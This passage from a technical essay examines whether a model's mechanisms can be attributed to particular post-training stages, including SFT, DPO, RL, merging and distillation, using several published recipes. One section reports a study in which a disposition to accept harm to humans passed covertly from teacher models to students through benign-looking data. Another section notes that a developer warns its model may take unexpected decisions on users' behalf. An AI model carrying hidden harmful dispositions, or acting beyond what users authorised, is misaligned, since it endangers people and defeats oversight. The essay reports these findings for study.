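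SFT can also work against earlier RL. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) rewrites the SFT update as an RL update that rewards matching the demonstration and divides by the model's current probability of that response, so rarer responses get stronger updates. If RL has taught a model to avoid certain responses and the next SFT dataset demonstrates them, SFT will make its strongest updates toward the responses RL suppressed.

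Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, offer proofs that the two methods cannot be separated in either order. For SFT followed by RL, they assume that SFT has matched its data exactly and that RL then reaches the optimum described above. The SFT loss rises by

C = average over prompts of [ log Z(x) − average of r(x, y)/β ]

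which is never negative. This is less surprising than it sounds. C equals the KL divergence between the models before and after RL, and a model that already fits its data perfectly can only fit them worse by moving. The experiments are more informative, if small. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, RL after SFT raised the SFT loss of Qwen3-0.6B, and SFT after RL lowered the reward. So what a stage had achieved at its own checkpoint is not a reliable measure of what it contributes to the final model.

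### What "produced" can mean

Suppose a researcher can run any combination of stages and finds that a behaviour scores 0 in the base model, 2 after SFT alone, 1 after DPO alone and 6 after both.

If we apply SFT first, it adds 2 points and DPO adds the other 4. If we apply DPO first, it adds 1 point and SFT adds the other 5. Together the two stages add 6 points, which is 3 more than the sum of what each adds alone. Those 3 points appear only when both stages run, and no further measurement would show which stage produced them.

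The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, averages each stage's credit over the possible orders of the stages. SFT receives (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and DPO receives (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, which splits the 3 joint points evenly. Splitting them in proportion to the separate scores instead gives SFT 4 and DPO 2. Both splits add up to 6. The Shapley rule has attractive properties, such as giving equal credit to stages that contribute equally, but its output is a convention for sharing credit, not a discovery about the model. It also requires the two stages together to have the same score in either order. If DPO followed by SFT scored 3 instead of 6, there would be no single total to share.

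Interactions of this sort do occur. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reports RL runs with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With RL alone, the reward stayed near zero at first, whereas models that had already had SFT improved faster. The paper explains that SFT raises the chance of a fully correct attempt, and RL needs such attempts to learn from. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. At 90% per step, about one in three does. SFT's share of the final score is then hard to define, much as it is hard to say what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

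The statement "stage X produced mechanism Y" can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence. Suppose the recipe runs SFT before DPO, and we count the behaviour in the worked example as present at a score of 3 or higher.

| Meaning | Evidence required | True of SFT? | True of DPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y first appears at X | Checkpoints before and after X | No | Yes |
| Y disappears if X is omitted | A training run without X | Yes | Yes |
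| X suffices alone | A run of X alone on the base model | No | No |

If the threshold is lowered to 1.5, all three statements become true of SFT and false of DPO. Omission can also mislead when stages duplicate each other. If SFT alone, DPO alone and both together all scored 4, removing either stage would leave the score unchanged, and a researcher who relied on omission would credit neither.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, build their definition on omission. The effect of a stage is

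τ = (outcome with the stage) − (outcome without it)

To measure the second term, they return to the checkpoint before the stage, skip that stage, and run the later ones with a fresh optimizer and learning-rate schedule. This answers a clear causal question, but the effects it measures are not shares of the score. In the worked example, SFT has an effect of 5 and DPO has an effect of 4, which add up to 9, although the score is only 6.

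Since retraining takes a lot of compute, Zhang and colleagues also estimate τ by calculating how a small change at one training step would carry through all the later ones. They tested the estimates on classifiers they trained in three stages on different data. For a language model that detects toxic comments, the estimates' correlations with the results of actual retraining were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three stages in order. For a model that classifies photographs of faces, they were only 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. The bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage, so early stages are generally the hardest to assess. The method requires a record of the training trajectory, optimizer states and settings, which a developer could keep but an outsider studying an undisclosed recipe does not have.

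### Five paths from the same base models

Liu and colleagues ran the fullest experiment on how stages combine, using political and social opinions. They point out that each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so studying a single sequence doesn't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited. They therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then RL (by GRPO), SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO.

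The training material came from American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ. The groups compared were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For party, 100 questions with 25 rewordings each gave 2,500 examples. The researchers made eleven versions of each corpus, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. This share determines how often the model is trained to copy the first group's answer in SFT, how often that answer is labelled the better one in DPO, and how often the reward favours it in GRPO.

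Models often ended up more lopsided than their training corpus. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and 85% of the model's partisan answers are Democratic, the amplification is 15 points. The table gives the average amplification over the eight corpora that were neither balanced nor entirely one-sided, counting only questions about party covered in training.

| Path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
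|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

With all three methods in the recipe, ending on DPO amplified the imbalance more than ending on GRPO did in eight of the nine combinations of model and opinion topic. Liu and colleagues conclude that order matters. It probably does, but this comparison changes two things at once. Only the last stage used the lopsided corpus, and the earlier ones used a balanced one, so swapping DPO and GRPO also changed which method received the imbalance. (The GRPO runs had no KL penalty either, so the additive formula does not cover them.)

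A cleaner test is to compare SFT–GRPO with SFT–DPO–GRPO. Both paths end with GRPO on the same lopsided corpora, and the second adds only a DPO stage on balanced data. That stage barely changed Llama at its own checkpoint, where the Democratic share of partisan answers went from 51% to 53%. Yet it cut the amplification in the following GRPO stage from 11.4 points to 0.2. OLMo showed a similar drop, while in Qwen the amplification rose from 1.9 points to 6.1. On the other two opinion topics, amplification also fell in Llama and OLMo and rose in Qwen.

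Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that all eight of GRPO's sampled answers to a prompt tend to agree. GRPO learns from differences in reward among those answers, so it learns little when they agree. This explanation fits the results for Llama and OLMo, but those for Qwen must have another cause. An outsider who knew the full sequence of methods would still not know whether DPO had weakened or strengthened the next stage.

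The order of the stages also affected how hard it was to remove an opinion. The researchers took eleven SFT checkpoints of each model, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and varied the corpus in the last stage to see whether any mixture would bring the model back to an even split. A second round of SFT always succeeded, but when DPO and then GRPO followed, no mixture worked for 4 of the 11 Llama checkpoints, 5 of the Qwen ones and 8 of the OLMo ones. Running GRPO before DPO lowered the number of failures to 3 for Llama and 0 for OLMo but raised it to 7 for Qwen.

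Training history affected stability among the models that ended up leaning Democratic, as in the earlier Republican example. For two-stage Llama models, the following share of answers flipped to the Republican side.

| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt orders the opposite answer | Last stage's weight update halved |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

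The models that started out Republican were the hardest to move with a prompt and the easiest to move by weakening the last update.

Liu and colleagues knew each model's training history and sorted the models by it. Inferring an unknown history from how a chat model responds to probing would require evidence that no other recipe produces the same response, and the data don't show that. Each row pools different methods and mixtures, and "Democratic" covers any share of the partisan answers from 60% up. Halving the last update also requires the checkpoint before it, which an outsider doesn't have.

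### Do extra assumptions make the split possible?

A defender of stage attribution can reply that real updates are not arbitrary vectors, and that a sum can be separated if its parts have enough structure, much as software can separate two instruments in a recording. The usual proposals are that updates are sparse, that different stages change different weights, or that their updates are orthogonal (at right angles). *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) takes the orthogonality claim furthest. It finds that SFT and RL updates are nearly orthogonal and infers that what a model learns in RL forms an independent, extractable vector.

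It would help a lot if no weight changed in both stages. Suppose the total difference is (3, 0, −1, 0). There would then be four possible splits instead of infinitely many, because each of the two changed weights would belong wholly to SFT or wholly to DPO. But with a million changed weights, there would be 2 to the power of a million possible splits, and the outsider would still need evidence of which stage changed each weight.

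The assumption is also doubtful for SFT and RL. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that SFT moved 93% of parameters by more than a small threshold and RL about 20%. If those shares held within one recipe, at least 13% of all parameters would have moved that much in both stages. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained one base model separately with each method and found that the largest changes fell in partly different components. This gives some support for separation, but a partial difference in location is not enough to divide the total change between the two stages.

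Requiring the two updates to be orthogonal rules out much less. If the total is (3, 4), the updates could be (3, 0) and (0, 4), or (4, 2) and (−1, 2), since both pairs are orthogonal and add up to the total. Every point on the circle whose diameter runs from the origin to (3, 4) gives a valid pair. With n weights, the circle becomes a sphere of n − 1 dimensions, and also knowing the exact length of the SFT update would only reduce the possibilities to n − 2 dimensions.

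Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) found in *GRRR* that RL updates were nearly orthogonal to the SFT updates before them, but they had the intermediate checkpoints. Anyone who has the model from which RL started can easily extract the RL vector by subtraction. Near-orthogonality is weak evidence anyway, since two random directions in a space of millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

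Even a perfect division of the weights would not divide the behaviour. Imagine a model with two relevant weights, u and v, both zero in the base model, and a behaviour whose score is

u + v + 1.5uv

Suppose SFT changes only u, setting it to 2, and DPO changes only v, setting it to 1. The updates are sparse, non-overlapping and orthogonal, and we know which stage made each one. The scores are 0 for the base model, 2 for SFT alone, 1 for DPO alone and 6 for both, as in the worked example, and the 3 points from the product uv still belong to neither stage. Such products can arise in many places in real networks, for instance when one stage changes a layer that writes a feature and another changes a later layer that reads it.

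At best, structural assumptions could replace the missing checkpoints and help show at which stage a mechanism first appears. They could not show whether it would have appeared without SFT, because that depends on how the later stages would have trained a different model, which takes another training run to find out.

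## What becomes of a stage when models are distilled or merged?

So far, each stage has started from the weights produced by the previous one. A merged model instead combines weights from several models, and a distilled model learns from other models without receiving their weights. These recipes are easier to follow as a graph, with a node for each checkpoint and two kinds of arrow. A weight arrow leads from one checkpoint to another that starts from its weights or averages them in. A signal arrow leads from a model that supplies text, judgements or token scores to a model that trains on them.

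Other Llama models supplied training signal for Llama 3 in many ways. Besides the code expert, Meta split a multilingual expert off the pretraining run, trained it on text that was 90% multilingual, post-trained it, and used it to collect better annotations in languages other than English. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, earlier versions of Llama 3 also wrote questions about long documents and summaries of them for the SFT data, and graded code samples for it.

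A newer recipe is simple enough to write out in full. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes the training of a 314-billion-parameter Korean model:

- The pretrained model led to a preliminary SFT model, which the company used only to find weaknesses and build training data.
- The pretrained model also led, in a fresh run, to the general SFT model.
- The general SFT model led to seven specialist teachers, six trained by RL and one by further SFT.
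- The general SFT model also led to the final model, which trained on the teachers' scores.

Only two steps lie on the path of weight arrows from the pretrained model to the final one, so

W_final − W_pretrained = Δ_SFT + Δ_distillation

The six RL runs have no term in this sum, so the difference doesn't divide into an SFT part and an RL part, although RL very probably shaped what the model does.

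### Merged models

Suppose K runs branch off one checkpoint θ₀, and run i moves the weights by τᵢ. A merged model has the weights

θ_merge = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + α_K τ_K

In a plain average, every coefficient α is 1/K. Some methods let the coefficients add up to more than 1.

Suppose SFT and DPO are run on separate branches of the two-weight model from the previous section, whose behaviour scores u + v + 1.5uv. SFT yields the weights (2, 0), which score 2, and DPO yields (0, 1), which scores 1. Their average is (1, 0.5), which scores 2.25, more than either parent. Adding both updates in full gives (2, 1), which scores 6. If we count the behaviour as present from 3 upwards, only this last model has it, so the behaviour came from the merge rather than from either training run.

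Omitting a branch is also ambiguous. To remove DPO from the average, we could either leave SFT's coefficient at 1/2, which gives (1, 0) and a score of 1, or raise it to 1, which gives (2, 0) and a score of 2. DPO's branch then contributes either 1.25 or 0.25 points, and nothing about the model favours either answer.

At each reward-model, SFT and DPO stage of Llama 3's post-training, Meta averaged models from experiments that used different versions of the data or different hyperparameters. The model that came out of an SFT stage was therefore generally an average of several runs, and it need not match any checkpoint from those runs. If a stage is defined as one continuous run on one data mixture, what Meta calls an SFT stage contained several stages.

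Averaging the models from several runs makes a stage more repeatable. Suppose, as in the earlier example of reruns, that each run moves the model a distance s in a common direction and n in a random one. Averaging k runs keeps the common part and shrinks the random part to n/√k. With four runs and s equal to n, the merged model lies 1.12s from the starting point, compared with 1.41s for a single run. A range of variation measured on single runs would therefore be too wide for a merged stage.

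Even the base model can be a merge. As Upstage extended the context window of its 250-billion-parameter model to a million tokens, the model's average performance slipped. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage then merged four intermediate checkpoints into a pretrained model that was stronger than any of them.

Merging very different specialists works less well. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, averaged a 35-billion-parameter checkpoint with six specialists trained from it. The average recovered only 24.1% of the specialists' mean gain over that checkpoint. In general reasoning it scored 74.4, below both the original checkpoint (75.3) and the reasoning specialist (79.2). TIES, a merging method designed to reduce interference between updates, produced a model that scored 83.1 on business understanding, above the business specialist's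 81.3. A merged model's scores can fall outside the range of its parents' scores, so they are a poor guide to what each parent contributed.

### How several teachers train one student

Developers who want to combine specialists now often use multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which has four steps:

1. They train specialists for different domains, using SFT, RL or both.
2. The student, typically a general checkpoint related to the specialists, writes a response to a prompt from one domain.
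3. The specialist for that domain reads the response and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, and the student writes new responses.

The usual measure of disagreement is the reverse KL divergence. If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the divergence at one position is

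D = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

Suppose that halfway through a solution the student gives "so" a probability of 60% and "wait" 40%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. Then D = 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. Each term is weighted by the student's probability, so D heavily penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher, but it provides little direct training signal about tokens to which the student gives almost no probability.

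Solar Open 2 had twelve teachers: three for reasoning, five for agents and tools, and four for preference and alignment, including one for safety and one for abstention (declining to answer when unsure). Each prompt goes to one teacher, and the training system computes D over the full vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. Motif Technologies uses a signal that takes less compute, log(q/p) for only the token the student wrote. In the example, "so" would receive −1.10 and "wait" +0.69. Averaging these scores over the student's choices and reversing the sign gives the same 0.38.

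Neither company included a verifier's reward in the student's objective in this phase. Motif Technologies switched off grading of the student's answers. Upstage argues that a reward would be largely redundant because each specialist was trained with one, so the reward is already implicit in the specialist's probabilities. Upstage accepts that omitting the reward gives up a chance for the student to surpass its teachers. In return, it needs only one response per prompt, and the student has no reward to exploit.

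There is a mathematical reason to think that a teacher's probabilities can stand in for a reward. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, consider a single prompt whose answers are either right or wrong. Let P be the student's chance of a right answer. Their ideal teacher is the optimum from the previous section, π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, where π₀ is now the student and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The directions in which three methods would push the student's weights are:

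- RL on the reward: ∇P
- SFT on the teacher's answers: ∇P × (exp(1/β) − 1)/Z
- on-policy distillation: ∇P × 1/β

Here ∇P is the direction that raises P fastest, and the other factors are positive numbers. The first update therefore has the same direction under all three methods, so its direction would not show which method had produced it.

Real teachers can be far from ideal. Adhinarta and colleagues tested self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a reference solution. On Qwen3 models, its updates were less aligned with the direction of higher reward than GRPO's, and often pointed away from it. A specialist trained by RL from the student's own starting checkpoint should be closer to ideal, but they didn't test this case.

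### Rewards the student never received

A mechanism could originate in RL that the final model never underwent. For example, one of Motif 3's teachers went through an RL stage that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. If we ignore partial answers, declining has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about one in three. The student then learned from the teacher's token probabilities and received none of these points.

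Suppose a researcher finds a direction in Motif 3 that makes it decline to answer, and the general SFT model has no such direction. In the sequence of checkpoints leading to Motif 3's weights, the mechanism first appears during distillation. But it might never have appeared if the company had skipped the teacher's RL. Distillation and RL could then both have produced the mechanism, in different senses of "produced".

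Motif's chat teacher received 1.5 points for an acceptable Korean answer of 512 to 1,023 tokens and 0.5 for one under 256 tokens. The student's own objective contains no rule about length, so if the final model favours longer Korean answers, an auditor would have to look for the explanation in the reward used to train the teacher.

For one group of parameters, Motif 3's history does settle the question. All but the first two of the model's 53 layers contain hundreds of small subnetworks, and in each of these layers a router decides which eight of them process each token. Motif Technologies froze the router weights during both specialist training and distillation. Any change in them since pretraining must therefore come from the general SFT stage. (The routing itself can still change, because the routers receive different activations.)

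Solar Open 2 is less clear. Before training the specialists, Upstage built a general model with SFT and then RL on many domains, and the student appears to start from that model. If so, the final weights do contain an RL term, but it comes from the general model's RL run, which preceded the specialists' RL.

### The missing RL stage of Qwen3-8B

The same issue affects some popular research models. Alibaba put its two flagships, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, through a four-stage pipeline that included RL. It instead distilled the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models and Qwen3-30B-A3B in two phases. These six first trained on responses that teacher models had generated with and without visible reasoning. Then each generated its own responses, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of a flagship.

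The released Qwen3-8B therefore had no RL stage. "The RL stage of Qwen3-8B" could at most refer to a side experiment in which the Qwen team compared two ways of further training an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint from the first distillation phase on mathematics and code. RL raised the checkpoint's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0 to 67.6 using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 using 1,800.

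RL could still be responsible for some of what Qwen3-8B does. Its flagship teacher went through RL, and the flagships had started post-training on responses from QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model. A careful claim would be that distillation transmitted a behavior that RL may have produced in an earlier model. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B also differ in recipe as well as size, so if a mechanism is present in the larger model and absent from the smaller one, scale may not be the reason.

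### Does the student copy the mechanism?

Distillation compares the student's outputs with the teacher's, and different computations can give the same output. A student with fewer layers than its teacher cannot reproduce the teacher's circuit component by component, though it may learn a circuit that does the same job.

*Circuit Distillation* (2025) argues that a student trained only on a teacher's outputs must infer how to perform the task. Its method adds a term to the training objective that aligns chosen circuits in the student with the teacher's, and the resulting students outperformed those distilled from outputs alone. *OPMD* (2026) also uses the teacher's intermediate information, passing it through small trained translators into a frozen copy of the student and using the combination as the teacher. These methods suggest that ordinary distillation doesn't transfer all of the teacher's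 computation, but they don't prove it, since extra supervision might help a student for other reasons.

Behavioural evidence shows that a distilled model partly copies its teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained on Claude's recorded work. The student inherited every type of action its teacher used, but its successful runs shared only 20% of the teacher's tool signatures, and its failed runs 19%. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing how much two batches of Claude's own runs would share.

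Dispositions can also pass from a teacher to a student with a different base model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of human harm for an operational goal and the other to avoid it. On a separate test of such decisions, the harm-accepting version avoided harm 25% of the time and the harm-avoiding version 56%. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers.

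Three smaller students, two from outside the Qwen family, then trained on these answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 31% of test cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28% and 52%. The effects were weaker with Mistral teachers, and in that case one of the three students showed little difference.

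Much of the signal was in the about 2% of token positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. When Tang and Yen excluded these positions from training, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23 points to 10, and the gap between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. Excluding the same number of random positions did not noticeably shrink either gap. Many of the tokens at these positions were ordinary words such as "how" and "held", so someone reading the training data for its content would probably miss them.

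The disposition also transferred when the students wrote all the text themselves and the teachers only scored it. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and 36% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33% and 43%. Of these results, this one is closest to the specialist recipes, and it is good evidence that scores alone can transmit a disposition formed in another model's training. It is not evidence that the students copied a mechanism, because the researchers measured decisions and did not intervene on internal components.

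A shared mechanism is more plausible when teacher and student are trained from the same checkpoint, as in Motif 3. Both start with the same components, and training may well strengthen the same ones. Someone with access to both models could take a direction from the teacher and test whether it steers the student, much as researchers have done with base and chat models. If the architectures differed, they would first have to work out which components correspond.

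### SFT-trained and RL-trained teachers

What the student learns also seems to depend on how the teacher was trained. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from one reference model at each of two sizes, three by SFT and two by RL. They then distilled all five into a student that started from the reference model. The percentages in the table are calculated from their benchmark scores, where 0% is the reference model's score and 100% is the teacher's.

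| Domain | Teacher's training | Plain MOPD, 4B | Plain MOPD, 1.7B | MOPD with repeated merging, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | SFT | −4% | 34% | 63% |
| Law | SFT | 25% | 30% | 78% |
| Tool use | SFT | 4% | −39% | 104% |
| Finance | RL | 96% | 84% | 94% |
| Instruction following | RL | 93% | 66% | 95% |

With plain MOPD, the RL-trained teachers passed on most of their gains, while the SFT-trained teachers passed on at most a third. Each domain had only one kind of teacher, so the effect of the training method can't be separated from the effect of the domain. The SFT runs also used higher learning rates than the RL runs, and the medical and legal teachers learned from answers written by a different model.

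Distance from the student is probably the better explanation. Liang and colleagues observe that specialists trained only by RL tend to stay close to the shared checkpoint, which makes them comparatively easy to combine. Their own six specialists went through large-scale SFT and then RL. They measured compatibility as the overlap between the student's 32 most likely tokens and a teacher's, which ranged from 69% to 86% depending on the domain. Plain MOPD recovered 30.0% of the specialists' average gain, while a recipe that started from a merged model and changed several other parts of the training recovered 97.0%. These results support an effect of distance, but they don't show that SFT itself is the cause, because all six specialists had undergone both SFT and RL.

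A list of teachers in a technical report is therefore weak evidence about which mechanisms reached the released model. Motif 3's software-engineering teacher is the only one of the seven that the company specialised by SFT. Its skills may have transferred well, but an outsider would need access to the teacher to check.

The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose makes the graph more tangled. Their student starts from the average of the five teachers. After every 25 of its 100 distillation updates, except the last, they add 0.3 of a teacher's weight update τ for each domain in which the student still lags. For the 4-billion-parameter student, the additions come to

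θ_final = θ₀ + 1.1 τ_tools + 0.5 (τ_medicine + τ_law + τ_instructions) + 0.2 τ_finance + Δ_distillation

Here the teachers affect the student through both merging and distillation. Part of each specialist's update enters the student's weights directly, so the student could inherit pieces of a mechanism as well as learn to imitate its results.

Even these known coefficients don't determine what each teacher contributed, because the effect of merging also depends on its timing. Without any merging, average recovery across the five domains was 42.8%. Merging in the same total weight updates raised it to 86.9% when the researchers spread the additions over the training and to 79.0% when they made them all at the start. Recovery was only 23.3% when they made them all at the end, with no distillation afterward.

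## What do technical reports disclose, and what follows from it?

We can draw the training of Motif 3 as a graph because Motif Technologies described each step. Most developers disclose less. The table below compares three familiar releases with two from 2026. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter multimodal model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind family of models with up to 31 billion parameters.

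| | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 flagships | Kimi K2.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages in order | Six rounds of SFT, then DPO | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | SFT, RL | None named |
| Sources of SFT data | Human annotation, samples from earlier rounds | Model samples, older DeepSeek-V3 data | Model samples, curated answers | Model samples, human annotation | Not given |
| Amounts | 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, among others | "Thousands" of examples, then about 800,000 | 170 steps in the first RL stage | A "large-scale" SFT set | Not given |
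| Rewards | Reward model that picks responses for SFT | Automatic checks, later also reward models | Rules, a grading model, a reward model | Rules, length budgets, generative reward models | Not described |
| Merging or distillation | Averaging at each stage | SFT on text from RL-trained models | SFT on text from QwQ-32B | SFT on text from K2, K2 Thinking and in-house models | Distillation in Gemma 3, unclear for Gemma 4 |
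| Weights released | Base, chat | Base, R1-Zero, final | Final, no base for the 32B | Final | Base, chat |

None of these developers released the checkpoints between the stages, so any stage attribution has to lean on the written description.

### What a description can rule out

When a technical report gives the order of the training stages, it limits which stage could have first produced a mechanism. Qwen3 users can turn off the model's visible reasoning with a short flag in the prompt. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba introduced this flag in the third stage, an SFT run on answers with and without reasoning. If a researcher finds a component in Qwen3-32B that responds to the flag, the first two stages are very unlikely to have trained that response, because the flag was not yet in use. The third stage could have trained it, and so could the fourth, which rewarded the model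 for following the flag. The component itself may be older, since SFT could have attached a new trigger to something that already handled formatting instructions.

A clear statement that the developer skipped a stage is more useful. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT, and released both models. The whole difference between the two checkpoints is therefore the update from a single RL run. Stage attribution gets no cleaner than this without a staged release. But R1-Zero contributed only some of the text for R1's first stage, not its weights, so a mechanism that RL produced in R1-Zero may have a different origin in R1 or be missing there.

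*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* supports a weaker exclusion. It reports that Meta tried PPO, an older RL algorithm, but chose DPO because it took less compute and worked better. We can reasonably conclude that the models in that paper contain no PPO update, but reward could still have influenced them, because in every round a reward model picked the responses used for SFT.

### Rewards as hypotheses

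Moonshot AI describes one of its rewards in unusual detail. Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator that splits a task among several sub-agents working in parallel. To train this, the company used the reward

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_performance

The first term rewards creating sub-agents, the second rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete, and the third rewards the quality of the final result. The first counteracts the model's tendency to do everything in one sequence. The second is included because a model rewarded only for creating sub-agents will create many pointless ones.

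If a researcher finds a direction in K2.5 that makes it delegate more, r_parallel is the obvious explanation, but not the only one. Moonshot AI measured the length of a task in "critical steps", which count only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. Three subtasks of ten steps each take 30 critical steps in sequence, but 11 if the orchestrator uses one step to assign them and they run in parallel. A limit on critical steps therefore also favours delegation, even with λ₁ set to zero. The SFT data could also have contained examples of delegation. To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat the training, leaving out each factor in turn.

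Moonshot AI also reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end the model received no reward for delegation itself. If the company had published only the final reward, an outsider would have had no reason to suspect that the first term had ever been used.

Another K2.5 reward concerns length. Within one RL run, the company alternates between a phase with a token budget and a phase without one. In the budget phase, a correct response to a problem the model usually solves is rewarded only if it stays within the budget. On the older K2 Thinking model, this method cut output by 25–30% with little loss of accuracy, and the model repeatedly checked the same result much less often. It would be natural to look in K2.5 for a component that ends such checking early, and to consider the budget phase first as an explanation for it. The released models support this explanation only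 mildly. K2.5 used fewer tokens than K2 Thinking on six of seven benchmarks and slightly more on the other, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

Developers sometimes attribute a behaviour to a stage themselves. The Qwen team found that its models could give a sensible answer when someone cut their reasoning short, and credits this to the third stage, although no example trained it explicitly. One could test this by cutting short the second-stage model's reasoning in the same way, but outsiders don't have that model. In its launch post for the larger Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) warns that the model may take unexpected decisions on a user's behalf and blames training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. Kimi doesn't name a stage or compare K3 with a version trained on easier tasks. A developer's explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, since the developer knows the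 data and can inspect the checkpoints, but it remains a hypothesis until someone tests it.

### What silence and stage names leave open

Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with a thinking mode added. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models trained with distillation and a new post-training recipe that improved mathematics, chat, instruction following and multilingual ability. We can't tell from the Gemma 4 description which parts of that recipe Google DeepMind kept, or how it trained the thinking mode.

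A high mathematics score doesn't establish that a model itself underwent RL. The largest Gemma 4 model scores 89.2 on the mathematics competition AIME 2026, compared with 20.8 for Gemma 3 27B. Gains of this sort are often due to RL, but in Alibaba's side experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, distillation raised the mathematics score more than RL did. The description of Gemma 4 doesn't mention RL, but it may still have been used.

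The Gemma 4 report gives more detail about data. Google DeepMind included examples that encourage hedging, refusal and attribution to the text in the prompt, and reports that they improved factual accuracy. If a researcher finds a component that makes Gemma 4 admit uncertainty, these examples are a plausible cause. That explanation wouldn't identify a training stage, because the description doesn't specify which stage used the examples.

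A stage's name does not determine its objective either. The DPO loss in the Llama 3 paper includes an added term, weighted 0.2, that directly raises the probability of the better response, as SFT does. A researcher who reproduced this stage with the standard DPO loss would therefore be testing a different objective.

Even accurate knowledge of a stage's data is a poor guide to what the stage can change. Moonshot AI used no images in K2.5's SFT data. The examples handled pictures only through program code, yet this was enough to make the model use tools on images, probably because pretraining had already tied images to text. Transfer also ran the other way. After RL on visual tasks, the model's scores on three text benchmarks rose:

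| Benchmark | Before visual RL | After visual RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

These gains are small and come from a single comparison, so they could be partly due to chance. Still, it is unsafe to rule out a stage as the source of a text mechanism just because its tasks were visual, or to rule out K2.5's SFT as the source of a visual mechanism.

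Counting stages by a report's headings is no more reliable. *Kimi K2.5* has two headings in its post-training part, SFT and RL, but an earlier part describes RL on visual tasks, further fine-tuning on the best outputs of that RL, and "subsequent joint RL stages". Some of these may have been preparatory experiments. If they were all steps towards the released model, it went through at least four training runs rather than the two that the headings suggest.

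Readers also cannot calculate how much compute each stage received from the number of stages or steps. The first RL stage of Qwen3-235B-A22B took 170 steps and raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. Those 170 steps would have generated about 3.5 billion tokens if each used 128 prompts with 16 responses of 10,000 tokens, but about 0.4 billion if each used 64 prompts with 8 responses of 5,000 tokens. Compute would not measure a stage's influence anyway, since a short run can change a behaviour that a much longer one left unchanged.

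### Did R1's third stage start again from the base model?

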